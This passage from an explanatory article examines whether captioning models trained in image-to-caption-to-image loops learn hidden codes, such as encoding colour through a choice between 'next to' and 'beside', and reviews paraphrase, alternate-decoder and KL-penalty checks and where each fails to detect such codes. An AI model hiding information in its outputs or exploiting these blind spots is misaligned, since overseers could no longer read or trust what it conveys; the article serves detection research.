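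Their method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards text that helps the reconstructor remove it. If the noisy activation could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. Li, Gu and colleagues similarly scored blended captions by how well they helped Stable Diffusion predict noise added to a photograph.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Writing defects per text, standard → Flow-NLA |
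|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The texts remained about as useful for classifying the original passages, with accuracy changing by less than one point. But most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can also favour false wording.

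Dingeto's own remedy was to train the language model under study so that chosen facts were easier to read from its activations, and the codes disappeared in his synthetic tests. This remedy has no direct counterpart in captioning, where the input is a photograph, which a developer can't train.

### Looking for a code in captions

A developer can paraphrase each caption y into y′, redraw the image from both with the same seed, and measure the loss:

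D = Sim(x, G(y)) − Sim(x, G(y′))

In the example with two colours, a paraphrase that chooses between "next to" and "beside" at random would reduce the average similarity from 0.7 to 0.6. Ordinary rewording also changes the picture slightly, so the developer should run the same test on the original captioner's captions. A drop in similarity that grows during training is a warning sign. Shuffling the sentences disrupts codes based on sentence order, but not codes based on the choice of synonyms.

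Paraphrasing doesn't expose a code if the paraphrase keeps the words that carry it. If the captioner calls every gold car a taxi, a faithful paraphrase will still mention a taxi. The false claims in Dingeto's experiment could survive in the same way, so the results for Claude don't rule out codes of that kind. The test can also give a false positive if the paraphrase drops a real detail.

Using a different decoder would expose the problem with "taxi" if the new generator did not train with the captioner and receives only the words. It will draw a taxi, and the similarity will fall. The developer must also check that the new generator still reproduces correct details, as Dingeto did, because a weaker generator would lower every score. This test would not detect any association that both generators learned from similar web captions.

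Freezing the decoder prevents the two models from developing a new convention, but it also prevents the decoder from improving. The captioner can still find the decoder's existing quirks. CycleGAN's G could reproduce a chosen photograph from an altered map without any further training, so a frozen decoder can be manipulated, though finding such inputs is harder with sampled words than with pixels.

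A KL penalty discourages garbled text much more than it discourages a code made of synonyms. If the frozen reference model gives a nonsense word a probability of 0.0001 and the trained captioner always writes it, that word adds ln(10,000), or about 9.2, to the KL divergence. If the reference model uses "next to" and "beside" equally often, a captioner that always chooses between them according to the car's colour adds only ln 2, or about 0.69. With a weight of 0.01, as Bazzani and Mossing used, this code incurs a penalty of about 0.007 but raises the average similarity by 0.1.

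### Whether captioning loops have developed hidden codes

No published experiment appears to have shown a hidden code in a loop that turns images into captions and back into images. CycleGAN's code was in pixels, and Dingeto's codes were in artificial texts about activations. The drift in the translation game involved ordinary sentences, but the reward was for correct German.

CycleCap's captions are unlikely to contain a hidden code, because its generator was frozen and the captions improved on benchmarks that used no generator. A code can't have produced those gains, though the captions could still contain a small one alongside the useful detail.

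Unified-GRPO is more at risk of hidden information, because Janus-Pro learns both steps, UniWorld's decoder receives hidden states, and the KL penalty was too weak to discourage even nonsense words. The most informative test would be to give captions from before and after training, as plain text, to an independent generator. If the similarity rose only with the model's own decoder, paraphrasing the captions could help show whether the extra information was in the choice of words or was never in the text.
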